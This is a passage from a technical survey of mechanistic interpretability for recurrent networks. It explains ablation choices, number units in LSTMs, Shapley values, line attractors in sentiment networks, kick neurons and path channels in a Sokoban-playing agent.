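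The results largely agreed with the typo test, so the layers that responded longest also disturbed the predictions longest. But they agreed only about duration, and ablating output contributions in the same network had ranked the fast bottom layer second in importance. The mixed-state test also covers only each layer's direct route to the output. In the LSTM that Chien and colleagues studied, the first layer has no direct route, so it affects the output only through the second layer's response.

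## Removing hidden units one at a time and in groups

Ablation measures a unit's influence directly, but the details of the experiment can decide whether the unit looks essential or useless.

### The replacement value, the time steps and the control group

A researcher can replace a unit's value with zero, its average or its value from a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) call these methods zero, mean and interchange ablation in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Rodrigues and Kang used interchange ablation on the states of their maze network.

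Suppose a network picks the plural form of a verb whenever this score is positive:

```
score = 10 ( h − 0.9 ) + e
```

Unit h has a value of 1.0 after a plural subject and 0.8 after a singular one. The term e represents weaker evidence from the other units and equals +0.2 after a plural subject and −0.2 after a singular one.

| Replacement for h | Score, singular subject | Score, plural subject | Accuracy |
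|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Zero | −9.2 | −8.8 | 50% |
| Mean (0.9) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Value from a sentence with the other number | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0% |

Zero ablation makes h look like a specialized plural unit, because the network predicts "singular" every time and so fails only on plural subjects. Mean ablation makes h look dispensable, because the network still gets every sentence right using the other units. Interchange ablation makes every prediction wrong, so h overrides the other units when their signals conflict.

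A common objection to ablation is that it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. In this example, h stays between 0.8 and 1.0, so setting it to zero pushes the score far beyond its normal range. The failures on plural subjects come from that abnormal value, not from a lack of information in the rest of the network. Mean ablation can have the same problem, since a unit that is always −1 or 1 may average 0, a value it never takes. Interchange uses a value that the unit does take, although its combination with the other units' values may still be new.

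The researcher also has to decide how many time steps to alter. Zeroing an LSTM unit's hidden state throughout the sequence has the same effect as zeroing its cell state throughout, because the rest of the network receives only the hidden state, which is zero in both cases. The choice makes a large difference at a single step, because zeroing h(t) leaves the stored value in the cell, where it can reappear in the hidden state at the next step, while zeroing c(t) erases it.

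The right control group depends on how many units researchers remove at once. When they remove every unit in turn, they can compare the effect of removing each unit with the effects of removing the others. To judge the effect of removing a group of ten units, they need to compare it with the effects of removing many random groups of ten. The test of controller and integrator units did not show how much these effects vary between random groups.

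Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that even a well-controlled ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn a particular kind of unit, because the network was trained with the unit present. In separate work, they trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class. The networks largely worked without such units, and some performed better.

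### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz and colleagues found units 776 and 988 in an experiment that used seven kinds of artificial sentence, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
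| the boys most probably greet | 99.3% | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
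| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |

Removing any single unit had little effect on the easiest sentences. Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, mostly when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. But accuracy also fell by 17 to 20 points on sentences with "openly and deliberately" before the verb, where no noun intervenes.

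Picking the worst of 1,300 results tends to exaggerate an effect, but with 600 sentences the sampling error is at most about two points, far too small to explain losses of 44 and 33 points. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated the main findings in models with other settings and random starting weights.

Ablation alone does not reveal what a unit does. Unit 988 might store the subject's number, or it might only keep another unit's gate open. Lakretz and colleagues therefore recorded its gates and cell state as the model read sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets":

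1. At a singular subject, the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate opens to store the new value. After a plural subject, little enters the cell.
2. Until the verb, the input gate stays nearly closed, so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored value. The forget gate stays near 1, so the value does not fade.
3. When the model has to predict the verb, the output gate opens.

Unit 776 does the same with singular and plural swapped. The gates match this ideal except that the input gate does not close completely at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

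The output weights are consistent with the same interpretation. Unit 988 has a negative cell value after a singular subject, and its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so their product raises the scores of those forms. Its weights to plural forms are clearly separate from its weights to singular forms. The researchers found no such separation in two arbitrary units they checked for comparison.

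The recordings also explain why each unit matters for only one grammatical number. Unit 988 is already close to zero after a plural subject, so setting it to zero changes little in those sentences. Zero is therefore a normal value for the unit, which partly answers the objection that removing units puts the network in states it doesn't usually reach. But setting unit 988 to zero after a singular subject leaves both number units close to zero when the verb is due, and the intact model would rarely be in that state.

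### Backup units and a possible controller

The easy sentences must get their number information from somewhere else. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from activity at the subject, then applied the same probe at later words. They used sentences whose second noun had the other number. The probe stayed accurate on units 776 and 988. On the rest of the network, its score fell to about 0 near the second noun, where 0.5 would be guessing. A score of 0 means that the probe was consistently wrong, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. (A probe trained afresh at each word might still have found the subject's number in another form.)

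Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten units (1,000 groups tested, p < 0.01). Removing units one at a time had not revealed this effect, presumably because the remaining units compensated for the missing one. The short-range units may also cause some of the model's errors, because units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct grammatical number even when the model chose the wrong verb.

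The number units work only if their gates open and close at the right words. To find units that might control the gates, Lakretz and colleagues predicted each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure from the hidden state, then selected the few units with unusually large weights in that prediction. Removing these "syntax units" together reduced agreement accuracy across an intervening noun more than removing random groups did, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052 in five tests.

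One of them, unit 1150, has a particularly clear pattern. Its activity stays positive from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates toward 1 and the input gates toward 0, which is what a number unit needs to hold its value.

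The evidence that unit 1150 is the controller is still weaker than the evidence for the number units. The researchers removed every unit one at a time, and only removing unit 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance. Removing the whole group lowered accuracy, but this does not show which unit in the group was responsible. The large weights suggest that unit 1150 is the controller, but they have little effect if the gates are already saturated. A more direct test would be to set unit 1150 in the middle of a sentence to the value it takes after the verb and see whether the number units' input gates open.

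### Removing the most important units together

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the experiment with 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked all 1,300 units by the damage each did when removed alone, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after removing two units, and every network reached chance after fewer than four. Gender agreement was similarly concentrated, with accuracy close to chance after removing three units.

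In 7 of the 20 networks, the top unit was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so one unit performed the function of the two English units. In most of the other networks, the top unit was active for only singular or only plural subjects.

Removing more units pushed accuracy on these plural sentences below chance in every network, because the networks output "singular" in most cases. Random guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%. A network that always outputs "singular" scores 0% on plural subjects and 100% on singular ones, although it has equally little information about both. Accuracy on one type of sentence therefore depends on both the network's default output and how much information it has lost. The researchers found no such default for gender.

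The ablations also led to a prediction about intact networks. If only one or two units can carry grammatical number over a distance, the network should have trouble when a second subject appears before the first subject's verb. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the long-range units already hold the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives, so the network should fail on "watches". In the Italian tests of such sentences, the model fell below chance on the inner verb, while human readers stayed above chance. This result supports the ablation findings without depending on a choice of replacement value for the removed units.

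### When removing either unit does nothing

As with the duplicated unit described earlier, single removals can miss units that back each other up. Consider a network with this output, where both units have the value 1:

```
output = min( 1, h1 + h2 )
```

If removing either of two units leaves the output at 1 but removing both reduces it to 0, a ranking based on single removals would put both units at the bottom. An experiment that removed only the top ten units would therefore never test them together. Testing every pair in a network of 1,300 units would take 844,350 runs, and testing every group of three would take about 365 million.

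The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this case differently. It starts with every unit removed, restores them one by one and records how much each adds to the output. It then averages over all possible orders:

```
value of unit i = average over orders of
                  [ output with i and all earlier units
                    − output with the earlier units only ]
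```

If we restore h1 before h2, h1 raises the output from 0 to 1 and h2 adds nothing. In the opposite order, h2 raises the output from 0 to 1 and h1 adds nothing. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.5, and the two values add up to the whole output.

The Shapley value does not, however, distinguish a backup from a necessary partner. These three networks all give each unit 0.5 when both units are 1:

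| Output | Loss from removing h1 | Loss from removing h2 | Loss from removing both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| h1 × h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If two units are backups for each other, removing both reduces performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The joint loss is smaller than that sum if the network needs both units together, and equal to it if they act independently. A researcher who plans to remove or repair a unit needs this comparison as well as the Shapley values.

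Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 12 units, there are 4,096 possible groups to test, but with 1,300 units there are about 10^391, so researchers have to sample some of the orders in which units can be removed. Many of the sampled states lack hundreds of units, so the objection about unfamiliar states is more serious here than for single removals.

Attribution patching is faster but still fails to handle redundancy. Cirillo and colleagues explain that it estimates the effect of a replacement by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every component, whereas ordinary interchange ablation needs a forward pass for each. But in the redundant network above, small changes to the units don't affect the output, so both gradients are zero and the method would predict no loss even from removing both units.

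### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a large single-layer LSTM to predict the text of Amazon reviews and found one unit that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. This "sentiment neuron" became a well-known example of an interpretable unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment classification depended on an LSTM's sentiment neuron. They ran the LSTM over each review and trained a simple sentiment classifier on its final state. They then retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron, and again with only that neuron.

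| Dataset | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short movie reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units from the LSTM. Most of these classifiers beat the one that used only the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside that neuron.

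The table supports that conclusion, but it also shows that the sentiment neuron summarizes sentiment unusually well, even though the classifier can work without it. The neuron alone came within about three points of the full set on every dataset.

Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment doesn't show that the LSTM doesn't need the sentiment neuron. They removed the neuron from the inputs to a separate classifier and retrained that classifier, but left the neuron in the LSTM. Leavitt and Morcos describe the result as a minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, but the experiment tested how well a new classifier can detect sentiment from the remaining units. To measure the neuron's influence on the LSTM, a researcher would have to hold the neuron at a fixed value while the LSTM reads a review, and check whether the predicted words become less positive or negative.

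The result also depends on reading the state at the end of the review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, accuracy on the Stanford data fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole review was hardly affected. On the long IMDB reviews, one added word had little effect, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The final state therefore depends heavily on the last few words, and a ranking of units based on that state may partly reflect which units respond to those words.

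### Units that matter for one label

Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, looked for units that matter for only one kind of answer in a single-layer LSTM with 50 units. The network gives every word in a text one of nine labels, such as the beginning of a person's name, the inside of an organization's name, or no name at all. They scored each unit i for each label j:

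```
contribution(i, j, t) = W(i, j) × h_i(t)

sensitivity(i, j) = average contribution when the network predicts j
                    − average contribution when it predicts another label
```

The score depends on both the unit's activity and W(i, j), the readout weight from the unit to the label. Unit 10 had a high score for only one label, the beginning of a miscellaneous name. Unit 17 had high scores for two labels, and unit 7 for none.

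For each of four labels, Xin and colleagues then set units to zero one after another, starting with those most sensitive to that label. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than accuracy on the others, while overall accuracy changed little. Most words in a text are not names, so a network can stop recognizing a whole category of names with little change in its overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found the same pattern in image classifiers.

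The labels share some units. Unit 38 ranked seventh for the beginning of a location and fourth for the inside of an organization, and removing it worsened the network's predictions of both labels. In three further networks with different random starting weights, different units were important, but units that carried information about the beginning of one kind of name still tended to carry information about its continuation.

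The sensitivity score measures only a unit's direct effect on the output at the same word. Unit 7 never scored above 0.10, but it could still affect the output at later words through the gates of other units. Xin and colleagues leave open what would happen if they removed the units that seem unimportant for every label. They mainly compare the damage between labels, not with the damage from removing units in random order, so their results show that the damage is specific to certain labels but not how much better the ranking is than chance.

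### Ranking units without knowing what they do

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained three LSTM translation networks on different parts of the same data. They ranked each unit by its strongest correlation with any unit in the other networks, which did not require choosing a label or grammatical property. They assumed that a unit is important if separately trained networks develop a similar one.

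Setting the top 50 units to zero, 2.5% of the total, lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered the score by only 0.5 points. The same ranking worked for language models.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked units by their variance and by their distance from the average, both computed within a single network. Each of these rankings shared fewer than 10% of its top 50 units with the cross-network ranking, and removing units in either order did less damage than removing them in the cross-network order. Here too, how much a unit's activity varied was a poor guide to its influence.

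Another of their tests helps explain why removal experiments can seem to give conflicting results. They trained a classifier to identify each word's part of speech from the units of the translation network. They then kept only 10% of the units and used either the original classifier or a new one trained on the remaining units. The table gives the results for English.

| Units available | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
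|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The bottom 10% of units are almost useless to the original classifier, but a retrained classifier gets 80.6% from them. This result is compatible with those for number units because the sentiment experiment allowed retraining and the number-unit experiments did not. A unit can be essential to the existing network even if other units hold enough information to train a new classifier.

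The 80.6% is lower than the 91.6% from choosing each word's most common part of speech. The units may mainly hold partial information about which word is present. A new classifier can use that information, so its accuracy doesn't show that the translation network uses these units for grammar.

Dalvi and colleagues also found that representing months of the year involved only a couple of units, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen. Removing one unit is therefore more likely to reveal a unit involved in representing months than one involved in representing nouns.

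### Following information between units

In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) combined an information measure with removal tests. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units each to remember three yes-or-no facts and report them after a delay. In one task, the facts were the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. They trained 20 networks of each type for every condition, all at least 98% accurate.

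They divide the units into a set R and the remaining units, 0, and calculate:

```
I_R = H( X_in ; X_out ; Y_R | Y_0 )
```

The measure is the information shared by the input, the output and the units in R, excluding anything the remaining units also contain. If two units hold identical copies of a one-bit fact, each scores zero alone, because the other copy is among the remaining units, but the pair scores one bit. Redundant copies therefore affect this measure much as they affect ablation, whereas a probe would find the fact in each unit.

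To avoid testing all 4,096 sets, Hintze and colleagues started with all 12 units in R for each fact and repeatedly dropped the unit whose removal reduced the information least. For the removal test, they waited until the network had received all the information, then set groups of units to zero, from all 12 down to only the most informative unit. They used zero instead of random noise because an LSTM's cell state has no fixed range, so the same amount of noise would affect different networks differently.

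In all three types of network and both tasks, removing the units that carried a particular fact reduced accuracy on that fact more than on the other two. The separation was incomplete because many units carried more than one fact. The published curves compare the three facts with one another but include no random groups of the same size, so they support the measure but do not show how much better it is than choosing units at random.

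Hintze and colleagues also repeated the measurement at every step of the delay. In GRUs and LSTMs, the information stayed in the same units after about the first three steps. In plain recurrent networks, it kept moving from one unit to another. They attribute this difference to the architecture, but their results show that training matters too. When the delay length varied during training, the plain networks also tended to keep the information in place. With a fixed delay, the answer has to be readable at only one known step, so training puts little pressure on a network to store it in the same units throughout.

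In a plain recurrent network, a unit that carries a fact at one step may be irrelevant to that fact two steps later. Removing units at a single step therefore ranks them for that step only. Disabling each unit in turn for the whole sequence can make several units look essential to the same fact, even if each carries it only briefly.

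## Groups of channels and directions in the hidden state

When a fact moves from unit to unit, as in the plain networks that Hintze and colleagues trained, no single unit stores it. The lasting pattern may be a mixture of many units, or a group of units that act together.

### Directions and fixed points

A direction in the hidden state is a list of weights, one for each unit. The value along a direction is the sum of each unit's value multiplied by its weight. Writing along a direction changes each unit in proportion to its weight. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the others 0. Researchers ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it, which leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged.

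Even a hidden state with two units has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them. A probe finds the direction that best predicts some label, and principal component analysis finds the one along which activity varies most. Neither method accounts for how the network updates its state. A third approach does, starting from fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged.

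Let F stand for the whole update, so that h(t) = F( h(t−1), x(t) ). With zero input, a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F( h*, 0 ). Researchers usually find such points numerically. They start from states that the network visits and adjust h until the squared distance between h and F( h, 0 ) is close to zero. The search also finds states where the network moves very slowly, which serve the same purpose. Near such a state, a linear equation approximates the update, and replacing the network with this equation is called linearization:

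```
Δh(t) ≈ A Δh(t−1) + B x(t)
```

Δh is the distance from the fixed point. A is the Jacobian of the new state with respect to the old one, and B is the Jacobian of the new state with respect to the input, both evaluated at the fixed point. While the state stays near the fixed point, every factor in the product of Jacobians is A, so an input x changes the state k steps later by A^k B x.

### A memory written through one unit and held in another

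Suppose that linearizing a network with two units gives this matrix:

```
A = | 1    1   |         h1(t) = h1(t−1) + h2(t−1)
    | 0    0.5 |         h2(t) = 0.5 h2(t−1)
```

An input then raises unit 2 by 1.

| Steps after the push | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 |
| Many | 2 | 0 |

The push leaves a lasting value of 2 in unit 1, while unit 2 returns to zero. Pushing unit 1 directly by the same amount leaves a lasting value of only 1. The memory is therefore most sensitive to unit 2, even though unit 1 stores it.

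Eigenvectors describe these two roles separately. A right eigenvector r is a direction that the matrix only rescales, so that A r = λ r, where λ is the eigenvalue. For λ = 1, it is (1, 0), the direction in which the memory stays. A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓ A = λ ℓ. For λ = 1, it is (1, 2), and its entries state how much a push on each unit adds to the memory:

```
lasting change = (1, 0) × ( 1 × push on unit 1 + 2 × push on unit 2 )
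```

A push of −2 on unit 1 and 1 on unit 2 therefore has no lasting effect, although it moves both units at first. The push lies along the other right eigenvector, which has eigenvalue 0.5, so it halves at every step.

The effect of ablation depends on its timing. If a researcher sets unit 2 to zero at the moment of the push, the memory never forms. Setting it to zero ten steps later changes the final value by only about 0.002, while setting unit 1 to zero at that point erases nearly all of the memory.

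The same memory can also be spread over both units. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives this network:

```
h1(t) =  0.25 h1(t−1) + 0.75 h2(t−1)
h2(t) = −0.25 h1(t−1) + 1.25 h2(t−1)
```

If the input and readout weights are rotated to match, the two networks give identical outputs for every input. The memory now lies along (1, 1), so each unit might hold a value of 1. Setting unit 1 to zero for one step makes both units settle at 1.5, and setting unit 2 to zero makes both settle at −0.5. Zeroing one unit can therefore enlarge the memory or reverse its sign, because it also pushes the state along the fading direction. Neither number is a good measure of that unit's importance.

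This rotation leaves the outputs unchanged only because the network is linear. A tanh, a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) or a gate acts on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden state of a nonlinear network generally changes what it computes. Single units therefore have a special status in nonlinear networks, whether or not training makes use of it.

### A line along which networks count words

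In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied linearization to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and a simpler gated network on three sets of reviews. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, individual units were hard to interpret, but two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

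The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. When the researchers started the network from a random state and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A line of fixed points that draws in nearby states is called a line attractor. The network's position along the line can store a number, since the network stays where the last input left it.

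At each fixed point, the researchers converted the eigenvalues into time constants, the number of steps a change takes to shrink to about 37% of its size:

```
time constant = | 1 / ln |λ| |
```

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. After 175 words, about the length of an average Yelp review, about 84% of a change along the slowest direction remains, compared with about 17% along each of the next two. Changes along most other directions decay much faster.

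The effect of a word on the output along the slowest direction is then a product of two numbers, where w is the vector of readout weights:

```
lasting effect of a word ≈ ( w · r ) × ( ℓ · B x )
```

The second factor measures how far the word moves the memory. It was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The first factor measures whether the output depends on the memory. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points, which was aligned with the readout weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network essentially counts positive and negative words.

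Counting could account for all of the networks' accuracy on IMDB movie reviews. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, reached 88.5%, while the four networks reached 86.9 to 88.0%. On Yelp, however, the GRU reached 95.8% and the bag-of-words classifier 93.4%, so the GRU must have been doing more than counting.

The linear equation was also accurate only locally. Its error in predicting the next hidden state was about 10% of the size of the whole state, which may be a much larger fraction of the change that one word makes. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A line attractor is especially prone to this problem because it preserves an error along the line just as it preserves the effect of a word.

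The line appeared across architectures and datasets, although a plain network trained on Yelp also developed an unstable oscillation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports more generally that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A direction defined by that arrangement is therefore easier to compare between networks than a unit identified by its arbitrary number. For tasks with more categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the line's counterpart as a shape with one dimension fewer than the number of categories, such as a triangle for three.

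### Words that push the state off the line

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studies how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews handles phrases such as "not bad", because counting words cannot explain this. Shuffling the words in each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly that of a bag-of-words classifier.

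They looked for words that change how the network responds to the next word. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started the network's state on the line, fed in the word and compared the input Jacobian B before and after. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". These words pushed the state away from the line, and it returned over the next 5 to 10 steps. Until it returned, a positive or negative word moved the prediction by a different amount than usual.

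Two directions captured 96.2% of the variation in these displacements. Their average time constants were only 2.6 and 4.3 words, so ranking directions by how long they retain information would have placed them low. They also lay outside the top two principal components of the hidden state, so ranking by variance would have missed them too. Even ablating them would have little effect on the output for a review with no sentiment word soon after the "not", because the displacement matters mainly through its effect on how later words are processed.

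Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ablated this plane at every step and report that doing so disrupted the handling of context but left the counting of sentiment words intact. They also trained a GRU on a toy language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the next four. Removing the component of the state along one left eigenvector eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing the components along a pair of left eigenvectors eliminated the effect of "not".

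The GRU's initial hidden state lay far from the line, where it acted like "extremely" and gave extra weight to a review's opening words. Removing the part of this state in the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing the part in a random plane had no effect. The control is weaker than it looks, because with 200 units a random plane contains on average only 1% of a given vector's squared length. The initial state therefore probably changed much less in the control than in the main test. A better control would remove the same amount of activity in another direction.

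The researchers got stronger evidence by building the mechanism into a simple bag-of-words classifier. They added modifier words with fading effects and extra weights for the beginning and end of a review. The classifier's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The proposed mechanism is therefore enough to produce most of the GRU's advantage, though a different mechanism might produce the same gain.

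### Kick neurons in a network driven by noise

Fixed points are less informative when a network depends on continual input. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain ReLU networks to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each of which produces outputs with its own probabilities. The simplest one had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. The networks received only random noise and had to turn it into output sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov model's.

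One might expect a fixed point for each hidden state. Instead, the networks they analyzed, with 150 units each, had a single fixed point, to which activity always returned without noise. With noise, the activity circled along a closed orbit. Torre and colleagues divided the orbit into zones by how long the network took, on average, to change its most likely output:

| Zone | Average time until the output changes | Behaviour |
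|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 steps | Activity lingers, and different noise leads to different paths |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 steps | Small changes can start to grow |
| Transition | Less than 2 steps | Activity moves to the next cluster almost regardless of the noise |

The network spends its time away from its single fixed point, so linearizing around that point could not explain this behaviour. Torre and colleagues instead computed Jacobians at many points along the orbit and examined the units individually. In the two-state network, two groups of three units stood out, one group for each direction of switching. The researchers call these units kick neurons. Their pre-ReLU values are strongly negative in a cluster, close to zero in the kick-zone and positive during a transition. In the kick-zone, a little noise can therefore determine whether they switch on.

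Like a saturated gate, a kick neuron has almost no gradient when keeping it in place matters most. Inside a cluster, its gradient is exactly zero because a ReLU with a negative input has zero output and zero slope. Setting the neuron to zero for one step inside a cluster would also change nothing. Disabling it has an effect only if it is still disabled when the network would otherwise switch.

Torre and colleagues disabled the kick neurons and followed the activity for 60 steps, during which it stayed in its cluster. A model with a 5% chance of switching at each step would stay in one cluster that long only about 5% of the time. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot the next cluster. Interventions on control units outside the circuit did not disrupt the switching.

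The kick neurons receive input from two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, that accumulate the noise. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group. Blocking the noise that reached the kick neurons through the population that excites them also trapped the activity. The accumulated noise is better described as a direction in the hidden state, roughly the difference between the two populations' activity, while the switch can be traced to a few units with a threshold.

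The networks that imitated more complex models contained several copies of this circuit. Torre and colleagues caution that all their models were fairly simple, with symmetric transitions and few kinds of output.

When a unit affects both the output and the rest of the network, researchers may also want to measure the two effects separately. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) does this for a network that decides where to stop along a track. The method sets one unit's recurrent output to zero but keeps its connection to the output layer, then measures how far the most likely stopping place moves. Any shift must come from the unit's effect on the rest of the network.

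### Path channels in a Sokoban network

In larger networks, researchers may have to test dozens of components together. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over two billion game steps, without a built-in model of the game.

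The network has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that holds a grid of values for each channel and updates each square from a small neighbourhood around it. The levels are 10 by 10 squares, so the 96 channels contain 9,600 hidden values. The network runs all three layers three times before each move.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that many contain a plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will later be pushed to the right. (Some channels store this value a square or two away, which the researchers corrected for.) They sorted the channels into these groups:

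| Group | Channels | Counted as path channels |
|---|---|---|
| Future box movements | 20 | Yes |
| Future agent movements | 10 | Yes |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 | Yes |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | No |
| Next action, copied across the grid | 4 | No |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | No |
| No clear meaning | 21 | No |

To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the board but not carry anything over from earlier steps. This also kept its values closer to normal than holding them at zero would have.

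| Channels without memory | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |

The drop is about four times as large for path channels, even though 37 channels are disabled in each case, so group size alone does not explain the difference.

The drop for the other channels is small, but they include the eight next-action channels, which have almost complete control over the next move in the writing experiments. The network can recompute these eight channels at every move, so they have little need for memory.

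### Writing into channels and along probe directions

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the values in a group of channels according to their labels and checked whether the agent took a chosen alternative action. They compared the results with those from linear probes that earlier researchers had trained to predict future movements. Writing along a probe's direction changes many channels at once. The scores come from 10,000 moves.

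| Where the new values were written | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement probe | 20.7% |

The channels had only a small advantage over the probe for box movements, and the margins of error overlap (±2.1 points for the channels and ±2.5 for the probe). Their advantage was large for agent movements. The 53.2% figure probably understates the influence of the agent channels, because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers included moves that pushed one.

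Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse because they gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Suppose channel p determines the next move and channel q is a copy of p that the rest of the network doesn't use. A probe may give each channel half its weight, since both predict the move equally well. Half of any change made along the probe's direction then goes into q, where it has no effect.

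Making the same change to every channel in a group moves the hidden state along a direction with equal weights on those channels and zero on the rest. The experiment therefore compares directions that people chose by studying the network with directions chosen for prediction. It does not show that channels are better than directions in general, and a direction trained to control the agent might do better than either kind.

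The path channels also helped explain how the network changes its plans. The network extends paths from both the boxes and the targets, one square at a time, and puts negative values where a path hits an obstacle. These values spread back along the path and weaken it, so another route can take over. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive when a plan was about to collapse. This kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but only 48.9% for those that represent moves in the near future. The researchers suggest that negative values in the near-future channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between competing moves.

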